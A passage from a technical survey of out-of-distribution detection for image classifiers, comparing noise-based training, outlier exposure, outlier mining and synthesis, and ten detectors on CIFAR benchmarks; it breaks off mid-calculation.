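Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Multiplying an image by a large enough number takes it out of that range, so the theorem doesn't directly show that any valid image gets high confidence. To test how much of the problem remains, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 uniform noise images, multiplied each one by a factor $\alpha$, and looked for the smallest $\alpha \geq 1$ at which the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median $\alpha$ was 8.1.

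The scaled images are not valid, so their values were then brought back into the allowed range. After this step, 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. At $\alpha = 8.1$, about 88% of the values in such an image are exactly 1, so it is nearly white with scattered darker or coloured pixels. Overconfidence on meaningless inputs therefore also occurs among valid images, though this is an experimental finding about particular networks.

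### Two ways to train against noise

Hein and colleagues used their low-frequency noise as training outliers because it is easy to generate and almost certainly contains no real object. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with this noise and penalises the network's confidence on it.

CEDA lowers the confidence only at the noise images that training happens to sample. A slightly different image nearby could still get high confidence. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore searches around each noise image $Z$ for the most confident prediction and penalises that one:

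$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\;\max_k\, \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

The condition under the maximum allows every value in the image to change by up to 0.3, so a mid-grey value of 0.5 can become anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A change this large could damage the content of a photograph, but noise has no content to damage. The altered images that Hein and colleagues show have no structure resembling the training photographs.

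An exact search is infeasible, so ACET approximates it with projected gradient descent. The algorithm repeatedly takes a small step that raises the confidence, then returns any value that has moved more than 0.3 from its starting point to that limit. Training uses 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to move a value by 0.3. The test attack uses 200 steps of the same size, so it can change direction and find better solutions. ACET takes about as much computation as standard adversarial training, since every step needs another forward and backward pass through the network.

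The baseline for CEDA and ACET was a "plain" network of the same architecture. It was reasonably strong because all three networks used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that already reduces overconfidence. Training on noise did not harm classification on CIFAR-10, where the error was 8.87% for both the plain and CEDA networks and 8.44% for ACET.

### Results on noise, house numbers and CIFAR-100

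The table gives the AUROCs of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, with confidence as the detection score. SVHN contains images of house numbers. The LSUN images here show classrooms, and the ImageNet subset leaves out classes similar to those in CIFAR-10.

| Test outliers | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency noise, as in training | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The same noise after an attack | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
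| SVHN | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet subset | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

The plain network's average confidence was 82.5% on noise and 76.4% on CIFAR-100. Both training methods lowered the average on noise to the minimum of 10.0%, but only on fresh samples of the training outliers.

The two methods differ on attacked noise. CEDA's AUROC of 3.2% means that an attacked noise image had higher confidence than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 97% of the time, which is no better than the plain network. CEDA detected ordinary noise perfectly but could not withstand small, deliberate changes to it. ACET resisted an attack of the kind it had trained on, but a stronger attack might still succeed. Only a proved bound, such as those of certified detectors, could rule that out.

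Neither method helped on CIFAR-100. The FPR95 was 71.5% for the plain network, 72.0% for CEDA and 71.1% for ACET, so all three accepted about seven in ten of these outliers. The average confidence also barely changed, at 76.4%, 76.1% and 76.4%. On SVHN, CEDA reduced the average confidence from 80.0% to 32.7% and the FPR95 from 78.3% to 14.6%, while ACET reduced them to 26.3% and 11.8%.

This difference is easy to miss in an average. Over the four photograph sets in the table, the mean AUROC rises from 85.9% for the plain network to 88.8% for ACET, but all of that gain comes from SVHN. Over the other three sets, the mean falls from 86.2% to 85.6%.

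The same split appears when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset. ACET raised the AUROC on SVHN from 71.0% to 91.2%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.8% to 72.0%. For a classifier of handwritten digits, handwritten letters remained hard to detect, with the AUROC rising from 88.3% to 91.2%. Some letters, such as "o" and "i", can look exactly like digits, so expecting a perfect score would be unreasonable.

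CIFAR-100 did improve when the classifier's in-distribution was SVHN:

| Test outliers for the SVHN classifier | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency noise, as in training | 94.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| LSUN classrooms | 94.5% | 98.4% | 99.7% |

CEDA lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 35.0% to 20.5%, and ACET lowered it to 13.9%. Whether training on noise helps a classifier detect CIFAR-100 photographs therefore depends on the in-distribution data.

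ACET also made it harder to produce overconfident predictions by scaling images, but it did not remove the effect that the theorem predicts. The median $\alpha$ for the CIFAR-10 network rose from 8.1 to 45.3, and the share of images that were overconfident after the return to the valid range fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For the SVHN network, that share was still 50.2%. The median for the CIFAR-100 network stayed at 9.9, but none of its images were overconfident once back in range.

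### Why training on noise helped with some photographs

Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on outliers whose image structure resembles that of the in-distribution data, citing the LSUN results as an example. Their experiments establish this pattern but do not identify the features that the networks use, so what follows is an inference, with support from other studies.

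A CIFAR-10 classifier can learn to reject low-frequency noise because the noise lacks, for instance, sharp edges and fine texture. Learning this cue should not lower the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which have both. The unchanged average confidence is consistent with this explanation.

A crude detector shows how little low-level structure distinguishes CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) used the size of each image's PNG file as an outlier score, treating larger files as more likely outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the score identified uniform noise perfectly, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 48.3%, about chance. On SVHN it was 7.7%, because the house numbers nearly always made smaller files than CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector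 that flagged small files instead would score 92.3% on SVHN.

Images of house numbers compress well partly because they are smooth. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured how far each pixel differs from the average of its immediate neighbourhood and found smaller differences in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, than in CIFAR-10. Low-frequency noise is also smooth, because it is blurred. A network that had learned to give low confidence to images without fine detail would therefore tend to reject many house numbers too, even though its training data contained none.

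If this is right, training the classifier against unblurred noise would probably not have produced the large gain on SVHN. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that the best possible detector for separating in-distribution images from uniform noise ranks images by their probability density under the in-distribution. They argue that such a detector cannot be expected to help much with photographs of other classes. Density models trained on CIFAR-10 give an idea of how it would perform in practice. Serrà and colleagues tested one, Glow, which had an AUROC of 100% on uniform noise, 58.2% on CIFAR-100 and only 8.3% on SVHN. The SVHN score was so low because Glow assigned higher density to the smooth house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. Hein and colleagues used unblurred uniform noise only for the scaling test, so their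 results do not show whether the blur was necessary.

Smoothness cannot fully explain the SVHN classifier's behaviour, because its in-distribution images are also smooth and it can't reject smooth images in general without rejecting house numbers. It must have learned some other feature that distinguishes noise from house numbers and that photographs share with the noise. Photographs do differ from house numbers in low-level features. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on SVHN separated it from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 97.9%, whereas one trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 51.7% on CIFAR-100. The feature the classifier learned may be the spread of pixel values. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, while Hein and colleagues stretched their noise to the full range.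 A classifier that associated high contrast with noise would also become less confident on many photographs. This is a guess, and colour or the absence of digit-like strokes could have the same effect.

Most of the evidence about smoothness also comes from density models, which may rely on different features than classifiers do. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested theirs by combining the strengths of one image's spatial frequencies with the positions of another's patterns. The composite looked more like the second image, but its likelihood followed that of the first, so the model was responding mainly to texture and smoothness. A comparable test for CEDA would be to blur CIFAR-100 photographs by increasing amounts and see whether CEDA's confidence falls faster than the plain network's.

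## A classifier trained against millions of photographs

Training on low-frequency noise helped a CIFAR-10 classifier reject house numbers but left it as confident as before on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images as training outliers. That collection is broad enough to include most things people photograph. With this method, called outlier exposure, classifiers learned to reject noise without training on any and became better at detecting CIFAR-100. Part of the gain on CIFAR-100 is probably because CIFAR-100 is itself a selection from 80 Million Tiny Images.

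### How outlier exposure changes a classifier

The derivative of the outlier exposure penalty with respect to the logit of class $k$ shows what the penalty does to the network:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}(z)}{\partial f_k(z)} = p_k(z) - \frac{1}{K}$$

On an outlier image, gradient descent lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above $1/K$ and raises the logits of classes below it. If a ten-class classifier gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is 0.81 for the first class and −0.09 for each of the rest. The derivatives are all zero only when the ten probabilities are equal. Training on labelled images moves the probability of the correct class towards 1. Both kinds of image pass through the same weights, so the network can produce equal probabilities for outliers and confident predictions for labelled images only by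 learning features that tell them apart.

Hendrycks and colleagues either trained a new classifier this way or fine-tuned an existing one for ten epochs (passes through the labelled data). They removed all CIFAR images from the outlier collection. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf and colleagues followed the same training schedule and paired every 128 labelled images with 256 outliers, so the network processed about ten million outliers over 100 epochs.

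### Results on outliers of other kinds

For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues tested on eight sets of outliers. Three were synthetic: Gaussian noise, noise in which every value is one of two extremes, and random blobs with definite edges. The others were textures, house numbers, two collections of scenes, and CIFAR-100. The mean AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. CIFAR-100 had the lowest final score, 93.3%, up from 87.9%.

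Bitterwolf and colleagues later ran the published networks on uniform and low-frequency noise as well. The table gives their results for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted.

| Test outliers | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, outlier exposure | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.8% | 94.8% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| Uniform noise | 87.7% | 99.5% | 75.7% | 0.0% |
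| Low-frequency noise | 78.3% | 99.6% | 62.6% | 0.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9% | 99.5% | 48.3% | 2.0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 79.4% | 99.7% | 83.8% | 0.7% |
| OpenImages photographs | 83.2% | 90.9% | 66.4% | 27.1% |

Photographs were therefore enough to teach the network to reject both kinds of noise. Classification accuracy also rose slightly, from 94.8% for the ordinary network to 95.7% after outlier exposure. Most of the remaining errors are on varied everyday photographs. The detector still accepts about a quarter of the images in CIFAR-100 and about a quarter of those in OpenImages, a large collection of web photographs.

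The contrast is sharper with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset. Outlier exposure lowered the FPR95 from 99.0% to 1.1% on uniform noise and from 65.8% to 5.0% on low-frequency noise. With CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, the FPR95 fell only from 82.0% to 79.8%.

### Which training outliers help

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried different training outliers. A network trained on outliers made by adding Gaussian noise to the training images did not learn to detect new kinds of outlier, at least for complex in-distribution data. Real photographs worked better if they were diverse. A CIFAR-100 classifier that used CIFAR-10 as its training outliers hardly improved on the baseline. In another test, they used some of the CIFAR-100 classes as training outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, another detection score for which higher is better.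 The average was 78.5% with ten classes of outliers, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images did almost as well as a much larger number.

Bitterwolf and colleagues agree, but warn that the training outliers must not differ from the in-distribution images in some easily detected detail, such as the interpolation method used to shrink them. A network can learn to use that detail to separate its training data perfectly, yet become no better at detecting outliers that lack it.

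In their experiment with house numbers as training outliers, this narrow choice helped unevenly. The CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 100% on SVHN, the house-number dataset, but only 88.3% on CIFAR-100, against 87.8% for an ordinary network. On low-frequency noise, the AUROC rose from 78.3% to 91.2%. Together with the earlier finding that training on low-frequency noise helps with house numbers, this fits the idea that smoothness is the shared cue. Results on uniform noise, which is not smooth, were mixed. The AUROC rose from 87.7% to 91.3%, but the FPR95 got worse, rising from 75.7% to 92.0%.

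### The density ratio

Why should photographs of one kind help to detect photographs of another? It helps to start with a simpler network that has only to separate in-distribution images from training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues call it a binary discriminator. For an image $x$ it returns $d(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is in-distribution. With $\lambda$ training outliers for every in-distribution image, the expected loss at $x$ is proportional to

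$$-p_{\text{in}}(x)\log d(x) \;-\; \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\log\big(1-d(x)\big)$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of in-distribution images and training outliers. Setting the derivative with respect to $d(x)$ to zero gives the ideal output:

$$d^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x)+\lambda}, \qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

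The ideal discriminator's output rises with the density ratio $r(x)$ whatever the value of $\lambda$, so ranking images by either one gives the same AUROC. With $\lambda = 1$, an image four times as likely under the in-distribution as under the training outliers gets 0.8, and one that is a tenth as likely gets 0.09.

This ranking is guaranteed to be the best possible only if the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers. A kind of image that is rare among both the inliers and the training outliers can have any ratio.

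Outlier exposure has no separate output for the discriminator, but the ideal classifier combines the same discriminator with the label probabilities. Its confidence is

$$s(x) = d^*(x)\Big[\max_k p_{\text{in}}(k\mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}$$

Either factor can lower the score. Suppose there are ten classes, and a clear photograph of a dog gets 0.9 from the discriminator and a label probability of 0.99. Its confidence is 90%. A wolf might also get 0.9 from the discriminator, but if the classifier splits its probability between "dog" and "deer" and the top probability is 0.5, the confidence falls to 46%. An image that the discriminator rates at 0.02 gets a confidence of at most 12%, whatever its label probability.

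The second factor helps when the training outliers represent the test outliers poorly. In the experiment with house numbers, a discriminator that shared its internal layers with the classifier had an AUROC of 55.2% on CIFAR-100. Multiplying its output by the classifier's confidence raised this to 88.5%.

Outlier exposure also has a drawback, which Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical classifier that names the country of origin of one-euro coins and uses poker chips as training outliers. Each coin has a national side and a common side that looks the same everywhere. The best prediction for the common side is uniform over countries, which is also the intended prediction for a poker chip. Outlier exposure therefore gives both the same confidence, though any discriminator could distinguish a coin from a chip.

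Several other methods have ideal scores made from the same two quantities. One adds an extra class for outliers. Another trains the network's "energy", a quantity computed from all the logits, to be high on outliers. With Tiny Images as training outliers, these methods and outlier exposure all accepted between 24% and 30% of CIFAR-100. The choice of training outliers mattered far more than the choice of method. When Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with OpenImages, outlier exposure accepted 54% of CIFAR-100 instead of 26%.

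### Where neither density settles the answer

On uniform noise both densities are practically zero, and the ideal discriminator's output depends on which is larger. Suppose that at some noise image $p_{\text{in}}$ is $10^{-2000}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ is $10^{-2010}$. The ideal discriminator then gives a probability of almost 1 that the image is in-distribution, but if the two values were swapped, it would give a probability of almost 0. No training set of practical size will contain an image from this region, so the network can only extrapolate.

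Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend training on outliers whose density is positive everywhere, so that the ratio's denominator is never zero. This helps little when the training set is finite. Uniform noise has positive density everywhere, but a training set sampled from it will almost certainly contain no photographs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a discriminator trained against uniform noise, which should in theory rank images by density, with two density models for CIFAR-10, a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN++. All three detected uniform noise perfectly. On low-frequency noise, the discriminator had an AUROC of 47.1%, the variational autoencoder 91.7% and PixelCNN++ 77.9%. On CIFAR-100, all three were near chance. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences to random fluctuation, because neither kind of training constrains the network in those regions of image space.

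Two discriminators trained to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages photographs also gave very different results on noise, which neither saw in training. The large one trained by Bitterwolf and colleagues had AUROCs above 99.9% on both uniform and low-frequency noise. The one trained by Meinke and colleagues got 53.8% on uniform noise and 59.2% on low-frequency noise, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison is not clean, because the second network has only five layers and its training also limits how far small changes to an outlier can raise its output.

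Even among ordinary classifiers, results vary much more on noise than on CIFAR-100. The table compares three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without any outliers. They differ in architecture or in the random changes applied to the training images.

| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | Low-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, published by Hendrycks and colleagues | 87.8% | 87.7% | 78.3% |
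| Wide ResNet, Bitterwolf and colleagues | 89.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| ResNet-18, Meinke and colleagues | 90.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |

The scores on CIFAR-100 are within about two points of each other, while those on low-frequency noise vary by almost twenty points. The size of a gain on noise therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Outlier exposure looks like a large improvement on low-frequency noise with the first network, but there was hardly any room for improvement with the third.

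Outlier exposure may work well on noise because Tiny Images covers so many subjects and styles. The simplest rule for a network trained against such varied images may be to give high confidence only when it finds features of its own classes, and noise has none of those features. House numbers are all alike, so a network trained against them can learn to reject them specifically and never needs the broader rule. This is a plausible reading of the experiments, but the training objective doesn't enforce the broader rule.

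### CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images have the same source

CIFAR-100 poses the opposite problem, because the training outliers may be too similar to the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but other photographs of buses, wolves and bottles remain in the collection. These photographs came from the same web searches as the CIFAR images and were reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in the same way. The density $p_{\text{out}}$ is therefore substantial where CIFAR-100 images lie, so training gives the network direct evidence about them.

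CIFAR-100 was therefore at best partly unseen in these tests, while the noise sets had no comparable link to the training outliers.

The collection also overlaps with the in-distribution data. It still contains photographs of dogs and trucks that Krizhevsky did not select, and training on them as outliers lowers the classifier's confidence on images it should accept. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images in *outlier exposure*, the code repository for their paper. The subset leaves out images from the CIFAR classes and from the classes of two scene collections, along with images that have divisive metadata. This removes the known class overlap, but the images still come from the same source as CIFAR.

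The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it after Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu drew attention to offensive content in it. Meinke and colleagues supported the decision and made OpenImages their main source of training outliers. They kept a second set of results with Tiny Images for comparison with older work.

### Replacing Tiny Images with OpenImages

Comparing those two sets of results is useful. OpenImages, which has no special connection to CIFAR, contains about nine million training photographs that researchers shrink to the size of CIFAR images. The table gives the AUROCs that Meinke and colleagues reported for an ordinary classifier and for outlier exposure with each collection.

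| In-distribution and test outliers | Ordinary | OpenImages | Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 90.0% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 93.8% | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 against low-frequency noise | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 77.4% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers | 81.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 against low-frequency noise | 86.6% | 99.5% | 97.6% |

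OpenImages did slightly better than Tiny Images on low-frequency noise. But for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, the gain over ordinary training was only 1.1 points with OpenImages, compared with 6.1 with Tiny Images. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, OpenImages led to a loss of 0.3 points, compared with a gain of 6.2 with Tiny Images. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with OpenImages had an FPR95 of 52.2% on CIFAR-100, hardly better than the ordinary network's 56.3%.

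The discriminators show the same thing more directly, because their scores exclude the classifier's confidence. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator jointly with a CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 94.8% with Tiny Images and 68.3% with OpenImages. A discriminator trained on its own with OpenImages reached only 58.6%. So with OpenImages, most of the ability to detect CIFAR-100 came from the classifier's uncertainty, which an ordinary network has too.

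One explanation for the advantage of Tiny Images is that CIFAR-100 was drawn from it. Another is that OpenImages may contain a giveaway of the kind that Bitterwolf and colleagues warn about. They judge that it does not, but the scores of Meinke and colleagues suggest otherwise. Training their CIFAR-10 network with OpenImages raised its score from 84.0% to 99.7% on held-out OpenImages photographs, from 89.5% to 99.9% on scenes from Places365, and from 92.0% to 99.9% on textures. All of these were larger pictures that were shrunk to fit the classifier. On held-out photographs from Tiny Images, the score rose only from 91.1% to 93.6%. A network that partly relied on traces of shrinking would produce this pattern, and those traces would not help it detect CIFAR-100.

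Familiarity cannot fully explain the improvement. The published networks trained with Tiny Images improved from 83.2% to 90.9% on OpenImages, a collection with no special link to their training outliers, and this gain was slightly larger than their gain on CIFAR-100. Comparing networks trained on the cleaned 300,000-image subset with networks trained on an equally large, uncleaned sample would help show how much the overlapping classes contribute.

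A test with larger images gives some further support for using photographs as training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier for nine groups of animals from ImageNet and used the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers. The share of flower photographs it accepted fell from 60.1% to 21.1%. Noise detection did not improve as it had with CIFAR-size images, but this network already detected noise well, and its AUROC on low-frequency noise fell only from 98.7% to 98.0%.

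### Selecting the hardest outliers

Most pictures in a collection as varied as Tiny Images soon become easy to reject, and further training on them improves the network little. Outlier mining selects the informative ones. One such method, NTOM, repeatedly scores a pool of candidates with the current network and trains on those of a chosen difficulty, using an extra output class for outliers. A related method, ATOM, also applies small adversarial changes to the selected images. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the published networks of both methods with outlier exposure, all of which used Tiny Images.

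| In-distribution and test outliers | Outlier exposure | NTOM | ATOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 94.8% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 against uniform noise | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 against low-frequency noise | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100 against uniform noise | 99.1% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 against low-frequency noise | 98.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

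Mining brought small gains on uniform noise, where there was little room to improve, and lower scores on the hard pairs. The drop is severe for the CIFAR-100 classifier, given that an ordinary network scores 75.3% on CIFAR-10. The mined networks are DenseNets and the others are wide ResNets, so architecture may account for some of the difference. Overlapping classes may also contribute, because the Tiny Images photographs that are hardest to reject will often belong to the classifier's own classes, and a method that looks for hard outliers will select them more often.

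When Meinke and colleagues replaced the collection with OpenImages and retrained ATOM for CIFAR-10, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 78.3%, almost twelve points below their ordinary classifier's. On held-out OpenImages photographs, the kind of outlier it had trained on, it scored 73.4%, against 84.0% for the ordinary classifier. It still scored 99.5% on low-frequency noise. The adversarial changes may be partly responsible for the low scores, as Meinke and colleagues found ATOM's training inconsistent from one attempt to the next.

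Other researchers use selection to shrink the training set. Li and Vasconcelos resample the collection to favour hard examples and, according to Bitterwolf and colleagues, detect outliers about as well with the smaller set.

### Making new outliers

Because no collection of images covers every kind of outlier, another approach is to make outliers artificially. The easiest way is to alter in-distribution images. One earlier method randomly changes 10% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image and treats the results as outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator on these images. It detected uniform noise perfectly, but its AUROC was 47% on CIFAR-100 and 44% on low-frequency noise. The network had presumably learned to detect scattered wrong pixels, which are absent from both CIFAR-100 photographs and low-frequency noise.

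*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) alters images more selectively. Its method, ASCOOD, disrupts the features that identify an image's class and leaves much of the rest, so a synthetic outlier can keep a misleading background. That matters for datasets such as Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land. A classifier trained on Waterbirds may mistake an empty lake for a waterbird. ASCOOD did better than 29 other methods on this dataset, improving on the closest method's FPR95 by about 59% on outliers with misleading backgrounds and about 51% on conventional ones. These gains concern a learned association between background and label, which is a different problem from rejecting noise.

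Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, make outliers from the network's internal features and need no new images at all. They aim at near outliers, which they expect to fall between the classes. Late in training, the features of each class gather tightly around a class average, and these averages lie at about the same distance $m$ from the overall centre. Mixing two of them in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ gives a point closer to the centre. For $C$ classes, its squared distance is

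$$m^2\left[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\frac{C}{C-1}\right]$$

With ten classes, an equal mixture of two lies at two thirds of the usual distance from the centre. BootOOD trains a small extra output to recognise such mixtures by that distance. This training also makes the rest of the network place real images and mixtures further apart. BootOOD does not use the extra output after training.

For CIFAR-10, the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet was 92.4%, compared with 90.7% for a nearest-neighbour detector. For CIFAR-100, it was 83.1% on the corresponding near outliers, compared with 81.6% for a detector that uses the largest logit. Wang and colleagues describe smaller gains on far outliers. They followed OpenOOD v1.5, so their tests include no uniform or low-frequency noise. There is no reason to expect noise to land between two classes, so the good results on near outliers are weak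 evidence of how well the method detects noise.

The same comparison includes MixOE, which blends in-distribution images with real outliers so that training covers the range between them. On near outliers for a 200-class version of ImageNet, MixOE scored 80.1% and BootOOD 84.2%. The figures for BootOOD's rivals may be unreliable, because the table gives one of them, NPOS, exactly the same results on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100, which looks like a copying error.

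BootOOD's results also depend on which score is computed from the trained network. Wang and colleagues chose a score for each dataset using in-distribution validation images. For CIFAR-10 they used the length of the feature vector, which gave the 92.4%, while plain confidence gave 89.2%. On CIFAR-100 that length scored 43.1%, worse than chance, and they used the entropy of the prediction instead.

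## Ten detectors tuned on the same outliers

Detectors are hard to compare across papers because the papers use different networks and training outliers. Meinke and Hein tested ten detectors with 80 Million Tiny Images as the only source of training outliers. Three detectors trained on these photographs directly, and the rest used them at most to choose settings. Each detector kept the same settings for every test set, so none could be tuned to noise as ODIN had been in its original evaluation.

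The ten detectors were:

- **Plain confidence**, the baseline, is the largest class probability of an ordinary classifier.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** runs the network seven times with random units switched off and uses the variance of the predictions.
- **Evidential deep learning** replaces the softmax and the usual loss with versions meant to give better estimates of uncertainty.
- **A deep ensemble** averages the probabilities of five networks, each trained on adversarially altered images.
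- **The GAN method** trains an image generator to produce images just outside the in-distribution, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them.
- **ODIN** rescales the logits and adjusts the image before computing confidence.
- **The Mahalanobis detector** measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest class average.
- **ACET** penalises the highest confidence that an attack can find near each training outlier.
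- **Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on training outliers.
- **CCU** ("certified certain uncertainty"), Meinke and Hein's own method, combines a classifier with density models of the in-distribution and the outliers.

Most of the CIFAR classifiers were ResNet-18 networks. Monte Carlo dropout and the GAN method used VGG, an older architecture, and misclassified 11.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 4.7% to 7.0% for the others. These weaker classifiers may partly explain the two methods' low detection scores.

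### The order changes with the test set

The table gives the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | Low-frequency noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 87.3% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.6% | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Evidential deep learning | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.2% | 90.3% | 96.6% |
| GAN method | 82.9% | 81.8% | 73.0% |
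| ODIN | 87.5% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 82.8% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| ACET | 86.9% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.3% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| CCU | 94.2% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector scores 4.5 points below the baseline and almost the same as the GAN method, but on uniform noise it is perfect and 27 points better than the GAN method. Outlier exposure and CCU score highest on CIFAR-100, with the advantage of having trained on photographs from the collection that CIFAR-100 came from. ACET trained on the same photographs but did no better than the baseline.

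With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, the differences on noise are much larger:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Low-frequency noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 78.6% | 73.4% | 93.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 58.9% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Evidential deep learning | 73.3% | 65.9% | 29.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 76.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% |
| GAN method | 69.3% | 73.6% | 100.0% |
| ODIN | 79.5% | 76.8% | 93.5% |
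| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| ACET | 77.2% | 62.9% | 100.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 81.6% | 86.9% | 99.1% |
| CCU | 80.2% | 94.6% | 100.0% |

The deep ensemble scored 2.3 points below the baseline on CIFAR-10 photographs but almost 57 points below it on uniform noise. Its AUROC on uniform noise was worse than chance, and evidential deep learning's was even lower, at 29.8%. By contrast, the GAN method had the lowest score on uniform noise when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset and a perfect score when CIFAR-100 was.

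Newer comparisons contain similar reversals. In *RankOOD* (2025), an ensemble version of the Mahalanobis detector for CIFAR-100 classifiers has an AUROC of 43.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% on handwritten digits, while plain confidence gets 78.5% and 76.1%. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, the method in *VOLTA* (2026) reaches 90.2% on uniform noise but only 68.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its result on uniform noise is far above that of every other detector in the comparison except the Mahalanobis detector and Posterior Networks, both of which estimate densities.

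### How well one test predicts another

A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the detectors. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it for CIFAR-100 and uniform noise, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, we rank the detectors in each of the two columns of the first table. Tied detectors share the average of their ranks, so the three with 100% on uniform noise all get rank 2. The last column below shows the product of each detector's two deviations from the average rank of 5.5.

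| Detector | Place on CIFAR-100 | Place on uniform noise | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| CCU | 2 | 2 | 12.25 |
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 7 | −3.75 |
| ODIN | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Plain confidence | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Evidential deep learning | 5.5 | 8 | 0 |
| ACET | 7 | 2 | −5.25 |
| GAN method | 8 | 10 | 11.25 |
| Mahalanobis | 9 | 2 | −12.25 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 | 9 | 15.75 |

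The products add up to 24. The squared deviations add up to 82 for CIFAR-100 and 80 for uniform noise, so the correlation is

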